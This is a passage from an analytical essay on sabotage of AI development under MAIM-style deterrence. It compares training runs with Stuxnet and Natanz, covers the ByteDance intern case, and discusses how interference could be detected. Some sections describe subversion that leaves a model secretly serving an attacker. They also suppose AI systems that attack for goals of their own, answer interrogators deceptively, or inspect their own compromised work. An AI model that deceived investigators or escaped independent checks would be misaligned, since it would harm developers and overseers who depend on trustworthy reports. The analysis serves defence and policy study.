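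That result assumes that the winner takes everything. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. If so, a state that falls behind has less reason to attack. He proposes that the two governments improve their intelligence gathering, make their own systems harder to disable, and promise not to strike each other's AI projects. His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop a similar idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Their strategy would also protect the American AI industry and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it.

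But better protection might leave rivals with no option except open attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missiles alone, an arrangement they consider dangerously unstable. Iran's history gives this worry some support. After the 2020 explosion, Iran began to move centrifuge assembly into the mountains, and five years later Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants. But much else happened in between, including Iran's enrichment of uranium to higher levels and the collapse of the nuclear deal.

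Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. They wrote three months after the bombing of June 2025, and a much larger war has begun since. Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The comparison shows that states will sabotage a technology they fear, but it is a poor example of stability.

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* tries to estimate the probability of the whole argument, taking the United States as the leader. It gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney puts the chance of Chinese attacks that delay American AI by at least six months at 60 per cent, and if those attacks came, the chance of the United States backing down at 60 per cent. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent, which he describes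 as the chance that this dynamic slows AI by six months or more. By his own definitions that chance should be higher, because the first two steps already include a six-month delay and together come to 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that the attacks cause this delay and the United States also backs down.

### How AI development differs from a centrifuge plant

A developer makes a model in a *training run*, in which thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers, often for weeks or months, until it performs well on a vast amount of data. The developer periodically saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a *checkpoint*, so that the run can restart from that point after a breakdown. Iran could not restore a broken centrifuge this way and had to build another.

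The table compares AI development with the earlier targets. Participants in the MAIM debate make the points about monitoring and unpredictable results. The rest of the comparison is an inference from the historical cases.

| Feature | Earlier targets | AI developers | Probable effect on detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected result | Centrifuges failed at a roughly known rate | A new model's abilities are hard to predict | Longer |
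| Repetition | Thousands of similar machines | Few very large training runs | Longer |
| Monitoring | Operators relied on a few displays | Developers record performance throughout | Shorter |
| Independent check | Secret teams could seldom ask for help | Developers can repeat part of the work elsewhere | Shorter |
| Supply | Smugglers and middlemen | Mostly open purchase | Shorter |
| Outside record | Regular IAEA counts | No international equivalent | Longer |

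Whether monitoring or unpredictability matters more depends on the size of the performance loss. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) considers degraded performance fairly easy to detect, because developers test their models on standard tasks. Those tests would certainly reveal a large drop, but to detect a small one the developer must also know how good the model would have been without interference. Analysts of Natanz disagreed about the same counterfactual, and MIRI notes that developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task.

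If the scores of identical runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, and sabotage lowers the score by one point, then about one clean run in six would score at least one point below average. To make the difference three times its standard error, the developer would need about 18 runs on the suspect system and 18 on a clean one. A company can afford this for small models but not for its largest. It would do better to repeat a short stretch of the suspect run on separate equipment and compare the results, much as an engineer could have exposed fast16 by repeating one calculation on a clean computer.

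When Iran's centrifuges broke, the loss depended mainly on how many broke and how fast Iran could replace them. AI developers save versions of a model during training and can return to one from before the interference, so their loss depends mainly on how long they fail to notice it. If interference begins on day 30 of a 100-day run and engineers recognise it on day 40, they can return to the version saved on day 30 and lose ten days, plus the time spent investigating. If they recognise it on day 100, they lose 70 days. If they notice only after building another model on top of the first, they may have to redo both.

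Restoring an earlier version also helps only if someone knows which version is clean. Copies preserve any faults in the original, so Soviet engineers who copied the layout of a doctored Western chip could have reproduced its flaws. In this example, a developer that went back to the day 35 version would carry the damage forward and might blame its own design when the trouble returned.

American companies can usually ask a chip maker about a suspect part. A Chinese company that had bought restricted American chips through a middleman could not, and would be in much the same position as Iran with its frequency converters. Export controls might therefore delay the detection of sabotage more in China than in the United States.

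### Sabotage that leaves performance intact

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it secretly serve somebody else. Subversion is much harder to find because the model can still do its ordinary work well. The best historical parallel to subversion is probably Crypto AG, whose rigged machines showed no visible fault, rather than Stuxnet.

Delaney suggests that China could make the United States afraid to use its own AI for sensitive military work merely by claiming to have altered an American model. The behaviour of Crypto's customers suggests a weaker effect. Argentina and Iran had suspicions but no proof, and they kept buying. A government in a race might take the same risk with its best model. Unlike Crypto's customers, though, it could order a full investigation of a model made at home.

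Nobody has publicly documented a state sabotaging a rival's AI training. MIRI asks why, if the incentives are so strong, such attacks have not already appeared. Banerjee and Aarne answer that states have usually sabotaged military technology or critical infrastructure, so they would be likely to attack AI projects once AI became central to making weapons. Another possible answer is that an attack has happened but nobody has recognised it. fast16 was publicly identified more than twenty years after its build date, so a few years without a known attack on AI are weak evidence that none has occurred.

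### The ByteDance intern

A company has publicly confirmed one case of deliberate interference with model training, but the culprit was an insider. On 19 October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern that August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* reports that the intern worked for the advertising technology team. Quinn's *ByteDance Sacks Intern After AI Interference* adds that the intern was a doctoral student who was apparently unhappy with how the company shared out its resources. Futurism reported that ByteDance also informed the intern's university and an industry association.

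ByteDance said that the interference had not affected its online operations or any other commercial project, and that claims of more than 8,000 affected processors and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated (TechNode, 2024). International Business Times' *TikTok Owner Fires Intern For Sabotaging AI Research, Downplays Damage* quotes it as calling them "grossly exaggerated". The headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024) nevertheless presented a figure of $10 million as fact. ByteDance had an interest in making the damage look small, as Iran's president did in November 2010, but nobody has produced good evidence for the larger numbers.

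How long the interference lasted is unknown. The often-repeated "several months" comes from an anonymous commenter quoted by Futurism, who also said that the team's research in that time had been in vain. Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* cites a report by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian that one of the company's machine-learning teams had trouble finding the source of the disruption. If that is right, engineers noticed a fault some time before they recognised sabotage, as at Natanz. The only firm date is August, by which time ByteDance had identified the culprit.

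The case shows that one person with ordinary access can disrupt training at a large company, and that the cause may not be obvious to colleagues. It is much weaker evidence of how a foreign intelligence service would fare. ByteDance could investigate an intern by examining its own records and questioning its own staff, whereas a company attacked from abroad may trace an intruder only as far as a rented server in a third country.

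### When the rivals are AI systems

The MAIM debate is mainly about governments, but AI systems may increasingly carry out the attacks and defend against them. They might do so on behalf of companies or states, or for goals of their own. Wildeford and Delaney argue that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and habits, and that a swarm of AI attackers with no clear operator might make attribution impossible. Most of the other points below are inferences from the human cases, and nobody can yet test them.

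Several of those cases became public only because people talked, including Weiss himself and the sources who spoke to Sanger. An operation planned and run by AI would involve fewer people who could defect, boast or write memoirs, so it could stay secret even longer.

AI systems might leak secrets in other ways. They often leave detailed logs, and an investigator who obtained a copy of the attacking system could question it thousands of times, varying the question slightly each time. When Iran interrogated Hans Bühler, it had only one man to question, and he did not know the secret. But a copied system may also lack information about who set its task, and it may answer deceptively.

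The preference for silence also depends partly on human motives. Carson traces it in part to leaders' fear of public pressure, but an AI system has no voters. It might ignore an attack if its designers had told it to avoid escalation, or announce the attack at once if they had told it to report every intrusion. Researchers found restraint in surveys and war games, but the participants were human, so the findings give little guidance about AI systems.

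Sabotage that works partly by wearing people down, like Stuxnet or fast16, would probably be less effective against AI systems doing engineering work. They might not become demoralised or look for someone to blame, but they could still waste months trying to fix faults that a design never had.

The soft steel at the turbine works was equally consistent with tampering and careless manufacture, and thinking faster would not show which had caused it. A clever AI system would see sooner what further evidence it needed, but it would still have to get that evidence from a supplier, a clean computer or a second run.

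An AI developer would need a check that an attacker could not reach. Stuxnet infected the computers that engineers would have used to inspect the centrifuge controllers. A company that used one AI model to write its code, supervise its training runs and investigate its failures would be exposed in the same way, because a compromised model would be inspecting its own work. Investigating failures with a different developer's model would help, provided the two models did not share doctored data or tools.

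AI should speed up forensic work, and it helped analysts check their findings about fast16. In the Stuxnet case, however, most of the delay came before analysis began. The June 2009 version went undiscovered for about twelve months, and analysts took another five to link it to centrifuges. If AI had cut those five months to a day, the total would have fallen from about 17 months to 12. To shorten it further, AI would have to monitor systems constantly and identify suspicious faults before a customer complained. Attackers could use the same tools to test whether their sabotage would be detected.

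In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time to decide in a crisis. They add that one side might not know a rival had already compromised its systems through secret cyberattacks, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win.

After the Indian train derailment and the loss of Phobos-Grunt, investigators needed time to correct the first suspicions of sabotage. A system that retaliated within minutes would have acted on those suspicions.

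The figures used earlier for retaliation were a gain of 1 for punishing the right country and a loss of 4 for punishing an innocent one. If the suspect is 60 per cent likely to be guilty, immediate retaliation produces an average loss of 1 (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4). Waiting for an inquiry that settles the question, and then punishing the suspect only if it is guilty, produces an average gain of 0.6. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay itself causes a loss of more than 1.6. A developer that has lost ten days of training can easily wait. A government that believes its rival is days away from superintelligence may think that it can't, and such a government would be the most tempted to let a machine decide whether to retaliate.
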